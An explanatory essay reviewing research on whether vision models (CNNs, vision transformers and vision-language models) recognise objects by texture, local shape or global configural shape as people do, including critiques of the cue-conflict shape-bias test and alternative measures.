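# Global shape perception in vision models and humans, and what it means for AI safety

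## Shape, texture and the three kinds of vision model

Global shape perception is the recognition of an object from its overall form, meaning its outline and the way its parts fit together. People do it almost without effort, but image-labelling models can reach the same labels in other ways. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, on a photograph of a cat that kept its outline but had the grey, wrinkled skin of an elephant in place of fur. Most people who see this picture answer "cat". ResNet-50's output was 63.9% "Indian elephant", with nearly all the rest on a lemur and a black swan. Across 1,280 pictures of this type, people named the shape in 95.9% of the answers that fitted either the shape or the texture, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50.

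A content classifier is a model that decides whether an image breaks a rule about what may be shown. An overseer is a model that watches or grades another system's behaviour and reports problems. If either model responds to surface detail when a picture's meaning lies in its overall form, it can miss something that any person would notice.

### Texture, local shape, global shape, configural shape

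*Texture* is a repeating surface pattern that stays recognisable in a small patch. A stamp-sized square from anywhere on a cat's flank still looks like fur. Geirhos and colleagues also count many bottles standing side by side as a texture, although a single bottle is an object.

*Local shape* means the contours and parts visible within a small region. A square from the tip of the cat's ear contains a pointed contour as well as fur, while a square from its flank contains only fur.

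*Global shape* is the overall form of an object. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) distinguishes it from local shape with the example of a picture that contains only five loose wheels. The picture lacks the overall form of a bicycle, but a model that only adds up local evidence would score it higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a real bicycle, which has two wheels.

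*Configural shape* is the aspect of global shape that depends on how an object's parts are arranged, regardless of what the parts look like. A viewer can sometimes recognize an object from one distinctive section of its outline, such as a trunk, without using the arrangement. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed this shortcut by generating pairs of images from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. The pieces alone therefore don't determine which animal is shown.

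### What people rely on

The classic evidence on people comes from *Forest Before Trees* (Navon, 1977), which used large letters made of small ones, such as a large H made of small S's. The same small S's could also form a large S, so the large letter depends only on how they are arranged. In one experiment, students saw one of these figures for 80 milliseconds while they heard a voice say H or S, and pressed a key for the letter they heard. They responded more slowly when the large letter differed from the spoken one. The small letters had no significant effect, and all but three of the students never noticed that the figures were made of letters.

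Navon then asked another group of 14 students to identify one level and ignore the other. They took 462 to 477 milliseconds to identify the large letter, whatever the small ones were. Identifying the small letters took 573 milliseconds when the large figure was a neutral rectangle, and 664 when it was the conflicting letter. So the whole interfered with identifying the parts, but not the other way round. Size alone does not seem to explain this, since small letters on their own interfered with the listening task about as much as large ones did. Navon concluded that perception works from the whole down to the detail. However, *The forest revisited* (1981) reports that the strength of this effect, and even its presence, depends on how large the figure appears and where on the retina it falls.

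Children show a related preference when they learn words. Landau, Smith and Jones reported in 1988 that children of about two, given a made-up name such as "dax" for an unfamiliar object, extend the name to objects of the same shape rather than the same material or size. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, including Linda Smith from the original study, review the next thirty years of experiments in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*. They concede that the first experiment was small and statistically weak by present standards, but judge the effect robust across the later work. They also report that the preference tracks a child's vocabulary more closely than age, and that the youngest learners rely heavily on distinctive parts such as bills, whiskers and wheels.

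*Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out that the standard version of the children's task uses very simple objects, and that the correct choice matches the named object's shape exactly. A child can therefore succeed without breaking the object into parts or relating them to one another. The result is good evidence that children expect names to follow shape, but it doesn't show whether two-year-olds can recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts.

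### How an image passes through a CNN

ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network, or CNN. Its early layers slide filters a few pixels wide across the image and record how strongly the pixels at each position match each filter's pattern. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones. Pooling steps between layers replace each small block of values with a single value, usually the largest or the average. Pooling lets later filters cover more of the image but loses some information about exact position.

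A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. Each extra layer widens the field by a fixed amount and each downsampling step multiplies it, so in theory a deep CNN can easily take in whole objects. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that the part of the field with substantial influence is much smaller. A pixel in the middle can affect the unit along far more paths through the layers than a pixel at the edge, so influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve.

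In the simplest case, a network has *n* layers of *k*-by-*k* filters with equal weights and no pooling. Its theoretical field is *n*(*k* − 1) + 1 pixels wide, and the standard deviation of the bell curve is √(*n*(*k*² − 1)/12). With twenty layers of three-by-three filters, the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide, but the standard deviation is under 4 pixels, so about 95% of the influence along any one row comes from the middle 15. Doubling the depth roughly doubles the width of the theoretical field but widens the effective field only by a factor of about 1.4. In real networks, pooling and training both enlarge the effective field, but a bias towards local information remains. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) says that local connections can lose global context and encourage classification by texture.

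None of this prevents a CNN from using global shape, but a CNN can do very well without it. Brendel and Bethge built BagNet, a cut-down ResNet-50 in which no unit drew on more than a square of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the picture. The network scored each square separately and averaged the scores, ignoring where the squares were. They trained and tested it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the right category was among its top five guesses 87.6% of the time. For the tench, a large fish, the squares that counted most towards the right answer often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

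An ordinary CNN can rely less on global shape than we might hope. VGG-16, a popular network from 2014, scored 90.1% on normal photographs and 79.4% after Brendel and Bethge scrambled them into texture, which made the task much harder for people. The second result shouldn't be assumed to hold for all CNNs, because the scrambling method uses VGG's own internal features and fails on ResNets. In a separate test, deeper networks combined information from distant parts of the image more than VGG-16 did.

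### How an image passes through a ViT

A vision transformer, or ViT, replaces the sliding filters with attention between image patches. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, and fed them to the kind of network that language models use for words. At that patch size, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches. The model converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that represents the patch's position. For every patch, an attention layer computes how much weight to give every other patch and mixes in their contents accordingly. One extra vector, not tied to any patch, collects information for the final label.

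A single attention layer can therefore connect an ear in one corner with a tail in the opposite one, which a CNN can do only after many layers. But a ViT has to learn things that are built into a CNN. A CNN's filters are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A ViT's position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout when training begins, so the model must learn all spatial relations between patches from examples. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on ImageNet alone, without strong regularisation, scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. With 14 million images, ViTs came close to the best CNNs of the day, and with about 300 million they matched or beat them.

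*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared the internal workings of trained ViTs and ResNets. Each ViT layer runs several attention computations in parallel. In the lowest layers, some of these drew on nearby patches and others on the whole image, while in the highest layers all of them drew on the whole image. ResNets drew on more of the image only gradually, layer by layer. ViTs also preserved location better. In the final layer, each patch's vector still corresponded closely to that patch's position in the image, while ResNet features were much less specific to a location. Both properties ought to help with configural shape. But access to the whole image is not an advantage by itself, since large ViTs trained only on ImageNet never learned to attend locally in their lower layers and performed worse.

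A ViT does not necessarily use the long-range connections it has. Doshi and colleagues compared two ViTs of the same size and patch size, with similar ImageNet accuracy (76.35% and 74.96%). The first, trained on category labels, recognised both objects in 23.61% of the puzzle-piece pairs. The second, trained on images paired with text, did so in 77.78%. The architecture makes global shape available, but training seems to determine how far the model relies on it.

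### How an image passes through a VLM

A vision-language model (VLM), also called a multimodal LLM, answers in text. An image encoder, usually a ViT, turns the picture into a series of vectors. A connector, often a small network, converts these vectors into the same form as the language model's word inputs. The language model then processes them with the user's question and writes an answer.

This makes it easier for a VLM to list an object's parts, describe how they relate and use general knowledge to name the whole, but it also introduces new sources of error. The language model can't use detail that the encoder or the connector discards. It has also learned from a great deal of text which words tend to go together, so it can produce a correct answer that depends little on the image. For example, a famous illusion may prompt it to repeat the textbook explanation.

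*The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) shows on a small scale that the language side matters. Three VLMs from 2024 did a version of the "dax" task with toy objects, such as a green cube, presented as photographs or written descriptions. Overall, the models applied new names by shape rather than colour, and on the naming tasks they did so more strongly with photographs. With written descriptions, they gave more weight to whichever property was mentioned first. The preference for shape is only partly reassuring, because the rival cue was colour, not texture, and recognising a plain cube depends little on how its parts are arranged.

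### What "the way humans do" can mean

People who say that a model sees shape the way humans do may mean any of three things. One is that the model gives the same answers as humans. BagNet comes fairly close to this on ordinary photographs, but it uses small patches of the image that no person would rely on.

Saying that a model sees like a person may mean that it makes the same errors as people, which is more demanding than matching their accuracy. A person and a model can each be right nine times out of ten and fail on entirely different pictures. Brendel and Bethge show a photograph of a cleaver that both BagNet and VGG-16 got wrong. BagNet answered "granny smith" based on the apple-like edges of some sliced green cucumber, a mistake a person would be unlikely to make.

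Or they may mean that it works by the same mechanism, through steps like those in human vision. Behavioural tests present an image and record the response, so they directly measure only answers and errors. They can still rule out some mechanisms. For example, a model that reliably recognises both the wolf and the elephant cannot be tallying patches without regard to order. To find out which of the remaining mechanisms a model uses, researchers have to look inside it or interfere with it, as Doshi and colleagues did when they blocked attention between distant patches and measured the effect on recognition. The human mechanism is not settled either. Navon inferred from response times and errors that people process the whole first and the detail later.

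## Shape bias and the dispute over how to measure it

The picture of the cat with elephant skin comes from the cue-conflict test, the most widely used test of whether a vision model relies on shape or texture. Its images show objects with the shape of one category and the texture of another. The test produces a single number, the shape bias. Researchers still disagree about what this number measures, and some now deny that CNNs have a built-in preference for texture.

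### How the cue-conflict test works

Geirhos and colleagues first turned photographs of objects into black silhouettes and line drawings, which removed nearly all the texture. CNNs did much worse on these than people. But the networks had never seen silhouettes or drawings in training, so they may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore wanted images that were statistically similar to photographs but whose shape and texture matched different objects.

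They started with 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle, clock, knife and truck. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. They replaced any picture that one or more of the study's four CNNs misclassified, so that a network's later answers could not be due to a failure to recognise the source image.

Next they combined the pictures by style transfer, a technique that can make a photograph look like a painting. It adjusts an image until its layout of features matches one source picture and its overall feature statistics, which ignore position, match the other. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories, for a total of 1,280. The score leaves out the 80 images in which the two cues agree, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture.

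Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to cut short any further processing. They then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The CNNs chose among the 1,000 ImageNet categories, which the researchers mapped onto the same 16, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat". The score is

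shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where n_shape is the number of images for which the answer names the shape category, and n_texture the number for which it names the texture category. Answers that name any of the other 14 categories drop out. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) calls a model shape-biased if it scores above 50% and texture-biased if it scores below. It also defines a "shape match" and a "texture match", the percentages of the time that a model picks each label over all others. These two figures contain information that the ratio throws away, which became important later.

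The researchers also tested VGG-16 (17.2%), GoogLeNet (31.2%) and AlexNet (42.9%). Like ResNet-50 (22.1%), all three had a much lower shape bias than humans (95.9%). These networks date from 2012 to 2015, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Two further groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. The group told to ignore the texture answered almost exactly like the original group. The group told to ignore the shape and name the texture found this very hard, and still had a shape bias of about 70%.

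Geirhos and colleagues blamed the CNNs' preference for texture on the training data, not the architecture, because the same ResNet-50 reached 81% shape bias after training on stylised images. They also tried a cruder conflict between shape and texture, cutting an object's silhouette out of a texture image and leaving the background white. The CNNs' texture bias was weaker on these images. They considered this control hard to interpret and put it in an appendix, but it anticipated one of the main objections to their test.

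### From CNNs to vision-language models

Vision transformers were less biased towards texture than CNNs, and training on text increased shape bias further. CLIP, a pair of encoders from 2021 trained to match images with their captions, has a shape bias of about 60% in its large ViT version.

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) ran the test on 23 VLMs in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, presented at ICLR in 2025. In one version, the model chose from a lettered list of the 16 categories. In the other, it wrote a short caption, which a separate program matched to the closest category. Nineteen of the models managed the multiple-choice version. Their shape bias averaged about 62%, and only one, OpenAI's GPT-4V, chose texture more often than shape, with a shape bias of 47.9%. The highest score, 73.8% for a version of InstructBLIP, was still far below that of people.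 Captions gave slightly higher scores on average, but they were often too general to name any of the 16 categories.

The evidence is mixed for the paper's best-known claim, that VLMs are more shape-biased than their own image encoders. Most of the VLMs scored above CLIP's 60%, although often by only a few points. But Gavrikov and colleagues also compared 11 VLMs with the encoders inside them, and shape bias was higher in five of the VLMs and lower in six. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction, and they ranged from an increase of 7.4 points to a decrease of 9.5. The language model clearly changes the outcome, but this comparison doesn't show that it reliably increases shape bias.

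It seems to change the outcome by discarding one of the cues. In the three VLMs examined more closely, nearly all the confidence went to a single answer. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture categories were the top two answers in only 17.7% of cases. Yet the encoder must have passed on information about both cues, because rewording the prompt could bring out either.

Gavrikov and colleagues first changed the wording by hand, asking the model to "identify the primary shape in the image" or the primary texture. They then had a second language model repeatedly write new prompts, using the scores from earlier attempts. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little effect on accuracy. The model had scored 68.3% with the neutral question, so most of the movement was towards texture. The search tuned its prompts on the test images, so the range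 shows how much wording can change the score on those images but shouldn't be expected elsewhere. As with the people who tried to ignore shape, instructions shifted the preference without reversing it.

A VLM has no single shape bias score, because the same model can look close to neutral or fairly shape-biased depending on the prompt.

All of these VLMs date from early 2024 or before. No cue-conflict scores seem to have been published for the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear how much of the gap with humans remains. The newer results concern smaller systems. For example, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that using language to guide an image encoder's training shifts its bias markedly from texture to shape on a cue-conflict version of TinyImageNet, a reduced form of ImageNet.

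### Objections to the pictures

In the stylised images, the elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat. A CNN adds up local evidence from the whole image, so it finds evidence for the texture category everywhere but evidence for the shape category only in the object. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that this alone could shift a CNN's answer towards texture.

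Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, had already tested how much the background matters. They faded it to white in six steps, and they replaced category labels with a task closer to those psychologists give children. Each trial had three images: an anchor, a second image with the anchor's shape and a third with its texture. The researchers checked which of the other two images was closer to the anchor in a network's internal features. This method discards no trials, and a network that chose at random would score 50%.

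An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the shape match in 2% of trials with the original backgrounds and in slightly more than half with white backgrounds. Every other model's shape bias also rose, to between 70% and 80% for the ViTs. Tartaglini and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original labelling procedure for the models that allowed it, and found a very similar pattern.

So the background accounts for a good part of the original result. It is unclear whether the higher scores reflect anything like human shape perception, since an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also showed a rather strong shape bias in this task. The shape match always came from the same source photograph as the anchor, so their outlines coincided pixel for pixel. When the researchers moved the objects to random positions, the models still scored above chance, but less consistently. Their scores were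 lower still on unfamiliar shapes and textures, although trained models beat untrained ones.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found two more problems with the images. The first is that the shape and texture cues are not fully separate. Style transfer defines "shape" and "texture" by a network's internal features, which need not match what people mean by the words. The paper compared how well models recognised each category from the stylised cues, from silhouettes and from edge drawings. Results for the texture cue correlated with those for the shape pictures, although texture should have been unrelated to shape. If the stylised shape cue captured an object's overall form, its results should have tracked those for silhouettes, but they mainly tracked those for edge drawings. This suggests that even a high score on the cue-conflict test may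 largely reflect local shape.

The other problem is that the two cues are often unequal in strength. In one image, a keyboard has the texture of elephant skin and is unrecognisable. In another, a texture of clocks hides the shape of a bear. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape in some images and the texture in others, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. If people can't agree on what the texture is, it is hard to tell whether a model that ignores it prefers shape. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

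Burgert and colleagues also question the human score. Participants answered by clicking on outline icons, which could have nudged undecided people towards shape. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have rerun the original test with written labels to see how far the 95.9% would fall. The effect of the icons would have to be very large to bring the human score close to a ResNet-50's.

### Objections to the score

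Even with perfect images, shape bias can mislead because it is a ratio that does not reflect how often a model recognises either cue. Suppose that one model names the shape category for 8% of the images and the texture category for 2%, while another names the shape for 80% and the texture for 20%. Both have a shape bias of 0.8, since 8 / (8 + 2) = 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8, but the first model recognises neither cue in 90% of the images, while the second always recognises one. A model's shape bias can also rise without any improvement in its use of shape, if its use of texture declines faster.

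Kim and colleagues show this happening in ResNets that they deliberately degraded by storing the networks' numbers with less and less precision, from 32 bits down to 2. Accuracy on ordinary images fell, but shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. Judged by that score alone, the damaged networks would seem to have become more like people.

The list of permitted answers also affects the result. An ImageNet classifier ranks 1,000 categories, but the test keeps only those that belong to its 16 permitted categories. If a network's first three guesses for a picture are rabbit, cat and dog, and rabbit isn't on the list, the test records "cat" and credits the network with recognising a cat.

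The effect is large. Kim and colleagues report average accuracies for a range of ImageNet-trained CNNs on the cue-conflict images. With all labels allowed, the CNNs named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias that these averages imply is

- all labels: 4 / (4 + 21) = 0.16
- restricted list: 20 / (20 + 30) = 0.40

The networks and pictures are the same in both cases, but restricting the labels more than doubles the CNNs' shape-bias score. Correcting this flaw alone would therefore strengthen the original claim about texture. But with all labels allowed, three answers in four match neither cue, and a preference calculated from the remaining quarter is a weak basis for conclusions about how a network normally processes images.

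### A rebuilt test

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which has 6,000 images in 20 categories. People judge shape to be the most telling feature in ten of these, such as clock and hourglass, and texture in the other ten, such as strawberry and brain coral. Instead of combining both cues, each image now isolates one as well as the researchers could manage, and people check the results. Agreement among human viewers rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

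The scoring uses the model's full ranking of all labels. If the right category comes first, the image earns 1; if it comes second, 1/2; if it comes hundredth, 1/100. The average over the shape images is the model's shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity. One can still form a ratio,

shape preference = shape sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

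but the two sensitivities stand beside it, so a weak model no longer looks the same as a strong one. In the degraded ResNets, both sensitivities fell along with accuracy.

By this measure, the standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, which is almost exactly neutral, whereas Kim and colleagues measured 0.77 on the original images. Larger models lean towards shape on the new test. This was true of every version they tried of OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and DINOv2 (a family of ViTs that learned from images without labels). On the original images, only one of the three OpenCLIP models had a statistically significant shape preference.

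The new test also resolves a contradiction in earlier work. On the cue-conflict images, ResNet-50s that prefer texture are more accurate on ordinary photographs than ResNet-50s that differ only in their training and prefer shape, but among different architectures with the same training, those that prefer shape are more accurate. On REFINED-BIAS, models that prefer shape are more accurate in both comparisons. Models that are more sensitive to either cue are also more accurate, so the better models seem to make more use of both shape and texture.

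However, there are reasons not to take 0.49 as the true value. The researchers picked categories in which one cue is highly distinctive and which CNNs can recognise from that cue alone. This solves the problem of unfamiliar pictures, but the balance between the two halves then depends on which categories they chose. They also validated the test partly by checking its results against their expectations. For example, they expected adversarial training, which makes a network more resistant to tiny malicious changes to an image, to leave the network's preference unchanged. Only the new test's results matched this expectation, but that favours the new test only if the expectation was right. Most importantly for global shape, their definition of shape includes local geometry. Their example is an iPod and a comic book, which have similar rectangular outlines but differ in their details. A model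 could do well on such images without relying much on the outline.

### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

Burgert and colleagues think it is a mistake to measure what a network depends on by making shape and texture conflict. A network may follow texture when the two disagree because the texture is more conspicuous, yet still depend mainly on shape in ordinary photographs. They argue for removing a cue instead and measuring how much accuracy drops.

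They picked 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

- *Coarse shuffling* cuts the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and rearranges the tiles. This destroys the object's outline and the arrangement of its parts, but each tile is about 75 pixels wide and can contain an entire head or wheel.
- *Fine shuffling* does the same with a 6-by-6 grid. The tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so it also breaks up most local shape.
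- *Smoothing* with a filter that preserves strong edges removes much of the texture.
- *Greyscale conversion* removes colour.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second, and chose from an alphabetical list of category names, with an extra button for "not clear". The figures below are the share of their original accuracy that people and networks kept.

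| | Coarse shuffling | Fine shuffling | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP's ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

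A network that recognised objects mainly by texture should do very badly when the texture is removed, but the standard ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the strong texture bias found in the original test. The same row is also evidence against reliance on global shape. If the network relied on the overall form of objects, coarse shuffling should ruin its performance, but it keeps 83% of its accuracy. Only fine shuffling causes a large drop, to 28%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that what earlier researchers took for a texture bias may have been a dependence on local shape. Their paper is often cited in defence of CNNs. It does suggest that CNNs use more than texture, but it doesn't support the idea that they see objects as wholes.

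In the human row, performance also drops very little under coarse shuffling. People do perceive global shape, so a similarly small drop doesn't show that networks don't. With only 16 categories to choose from, one large tile containing a cat's face is enough to identify the cat. The coarse condition therefore shows that neither people nor networks need global shape for this task, but it can't show which of them would use it in a task that required it.

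Fine shuffling separates people from the older CNNs much more clearly, but every tile border adds a sharp edge that was not in the photograph. BagNet's success suggests that tiles of about this size can contain plenty of information for a network that has learned to use it, so some of ResNet-50's large drop in accuracy may come from the false edges. Some of the modern networks' advantage may come from training on images with pieces cut out or altered, which resembles the test. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They also chose the photographs that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, which is a slightly odd basis for comparing it with other models.

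They then applied the same approach beyond everyday photographs, training ResNet-50s from scratch with the same basic recipe on five medical datasets and five sets of aerial or satellite images. The medical models depended most on colour, except on a set of chest X-rays, which have no colour to remove. Shape and texture also mattered, but how much varied a lot between datasets such as tissue samples and retinal images. The satellite models depended less on local shape than models for everyday photographs did, but lost a great deal of accuracy without texture. This is presumably because categories like farmland and residential areas are themselves large-scale textures. The same architecture therefore relies on quite different features depending on what it has to classify. A texture bias is not always a defect, since a satellite model that ignored texture would be less accurate.

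### Are the two cues equally damaged?

A larger drop in accuracy can mean that a network relies more on the missing cue, or that the alteration did more damage. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem with Burgert and colleagues' work. There is no obvious way to match the severity of a 6-by-6 shuffle to an amount of smoothing. Burgert and colleagues had checked that each alteration mostly affected the intended cue, but this doesn't put the damage on a common scale. When Jiang and colleagues shifted a picture sideways by five pixels, a change that wouldn't matter to a viewer, the measures of preserved shape dropped substantially.

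Their solution is to ask how well one could still tell the categories apart after each alteration. They describe every image by a fixed set of handcrafted features, which record patterns of different sizes in 21 regions of the picture. Using undamaged images, they find the combinations of features that best separate the 16 categories. They then compute a ratio J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage from an alteration *c* is

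SDI_c = 1 − J_c / J_clean

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If J falls from 10 to 6, for example, the index is 0.4. An alteration that leaves the categories as distinct as before scores 0.

Jiang and colleagues then compared blur, which degrades texture, with a rubber-sheet distortion, which bends shapes without cutting them. At equal values of the index, all five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy under blur than under the distortion. This makes texture the more important cue, reversing the order that Burgert and colleagues found. ViTs generally kept more accuracy than CNNs under both alterations.

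I don't think this is decisive, because the index measures "equal damage" by the harm to a simple classifier that uses these particular features, and two alterations that harm it equally may not be equally harmful to a person. Blur also erases fine contours as well as texture. When Burgert and colleagues checked, a Gaussian blur of this kind kept only 66% of the shape information by their measure, compared with 80% for the edge-preserving filter in their main experiment. A gentle distortion, meanwhile, leaves the parts of an object recognisable and in their usual order. Some of what Jiang and colleagues count as reliance on texture could be reliance on small contours, which Burgert and colleagues had already concluded that models rely on.

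### Is texture bias built into the architecture?

In the ICML position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) criticizes both kinds of test. The original conflict images spread texture over the background, and suppression never removes a cue completely, so the network can still use what remains. Kayyam's solution is to replace photographs with pictures so simple that they contain no unintended cues.

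The training pictures are 28 by 28 pixels, and each contains either a striped square or a dotted circle of random size and position, so a network can solve the task perfectly using shape or texture alone. Kayyam trained several kinds of network from scratch on 5,000 of these pictures, then tested them on new pictures with the usual pairing, the reverse pairing (dotted squares and striped circles), texture but no shape, or shape but no texture.

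All the networks were nearly perfect with the usual pairing of shape and texture. When Kayyam reversed the pairing, accuracy on shape collapsed because the networks classified by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict and suppression tests agreed here. Kayyam concludes that texture bias comes from convolution itself, with its small filters and pooling. Kayyam argues that more data or better augmentation will only hide the problem, and that the field needs new architectures, such as ones with feedback connections or explicit representations of parts and wholes.

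The experiment shows that these small networks rely on texture when shape and texture predict the answer equally well, and that the statistics of natural photographs can't be the reason. No test on ImageNet could establish this. The experiment is much weaker evidence about the role of convolution. Kayyam also trained a ViT and a multilayer perceptron, a plain network with no filters and no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Both also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. Texture may be the easier signal in these pictures because it fills the entire object, while a square and a circle differ only in a few pixels at the edge.

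Kayyam's one architectural success is similarly limited. Forcing most of a CNN's units to stay inactive made it rely more on shape, with no change to the data, but the benefit disappeared on textured versions of two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

These results are even harder to extend to large trained models. Training on 5,000 stripes and dots doesn't require a network to learn about overall form, whereas CLIP was trained to match hundreds of millions of varied images to descriptions. Evidence from larger networks also suggests that training matters a great deal. A modern training recipe raised the same ResNet-50 from 28% to 62% under fine shuffling. Kayyam replies that training changes the behaviour but not the mechanism, so the bias returns when the images change. That prediction is testable, but not with stripes and dots. Architecture does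 seem to have some influence, since EfficientNet and a few other CNNs remained fragile under fine shuffling despite up-to-date training.

### Where the parties agree

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Kayyam, like Burgert and colleagues, objects to the background texture in the original images. Jiang and colleagues, who side with texture, accept Burgert and colleagues' distinction between the cue a model follows when cues conflict and the cue its recognition depends on. They point out that a CNN could prefer texture in one test and rely on shape in the other without contradiction.

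No one in this dispute claims that the older ImageNet-trained CNNs recognise objects by overall shape as people do. One side says they use texture and the other says they use local shape, both of which fit inside a small patch of the image. In the abstract of *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Kayyam attributes much of the conflict in the literature to researchers mistaking sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of global shape. Burgert and colleagues would emphasise a different point, but their ResNet-50 results fit Kayyam's account well.

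Newer models' better scores are ambiguous in the same way. CLIP comes closest to people in the suppression test, and its open reproduction prefers shape on REFINED-BIAS, but a model could get either result from informative local contours alone. Ruling this out requires images like the wolf and the elephant, which are made from the same pieces. The Configural Shape Score is based on such images.

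## Recognising objects from the arrangement of their parts

A model can show a high shape bias by relying on local contours, such as an elephant's trunk, without using the whole form. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023), Wen, Li and colleagues question whether a model that still recognises objects after their textures are swapped must be using the global arrangement of parts. Testing this requires images that keep the local contours but change the overall form, or the reverse.

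### Outlines and broken silhouettes

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) made both kinds of picture to test AlexNet and VGG-19, two CNNs trained on ImageNet. They first removed almost everything except the form. Neither network's first guess was right for any of 40 outline drawings that people named easily. VGG-19's first or second guess was "envelope" for 14 of them, probably because thin black lines on white look like an addressed envelope. The networks also failed on 20 photographs of glass figurines.

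The networks did better on black silhouettes. VGG-19 had the right label among its top five guesses for 20 of the 40. The number fell to seven for white silhouettes on black and nine for red ones on white, so colour affected its accuracy. But all the black silhouettes had the same colour, so the network could only have told them apart by their contours.

When VGG-19 was shown a silhouette of a bear drawn mostly with straight lines, its guesses included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but look nothing like a bear overall. The network also recognised 13 of the 20 manufactured objects but only seven of the 20 animals. Many tools have a distinctive part, such as the claw of a hammer, whereas animals tend to have similar parts in different proportions. Baker and colleagues proposed that the network relies on short stretches of contour and ignores how they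 fit together.

They tested this on six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised, including a camel, a hammer and a violin. In one version they moved the parts around but kept most of the local edges. VGG-19's top five labels still included the right one for five of the six, and for the sixth, a shirt, it gave "sweatshirt". People who saw these pictures for one second recognised 23% of them. In the other version the objects kept their overall form but had a sawtooth edge. People recognised 92% of these, and VGG-19 recognised none.

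The reversal is striking, but six pictures is a small sample, and the researchers chose pictures the network could already recognise. The sawtooth edge also adds a misleading cue. VGG-19 often labelled the pictures as dog breeds such as poodle or curly-coated retriever, presumably because the teeth resemble curly fur. Its failure shows that local detail can override the outline, but not that such networks have "no access" to global shape, as the paper concludes. Scrambling the parts also cut the probability of the right label by more than half on average. Some of that drop could reflect sensitivity to arrangement, although the scrambling also damaged a few local contours.

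Nicholas Baker and James Elder published a tidier version of the test in 2022. They cut silhouettes along the horizontal midline, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves, so that an animal's head might face left while its feet pointed right. York University's statement *Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (2022) reports that these "Frankensteins" confused people but not CNNs. Changes meant to make the networks more brain-like didn't change this, and none of the networks accurately predicted people's judgements trial by trial. Elder speculated that networks would need training on a broader range of tasks, not just naming categories.

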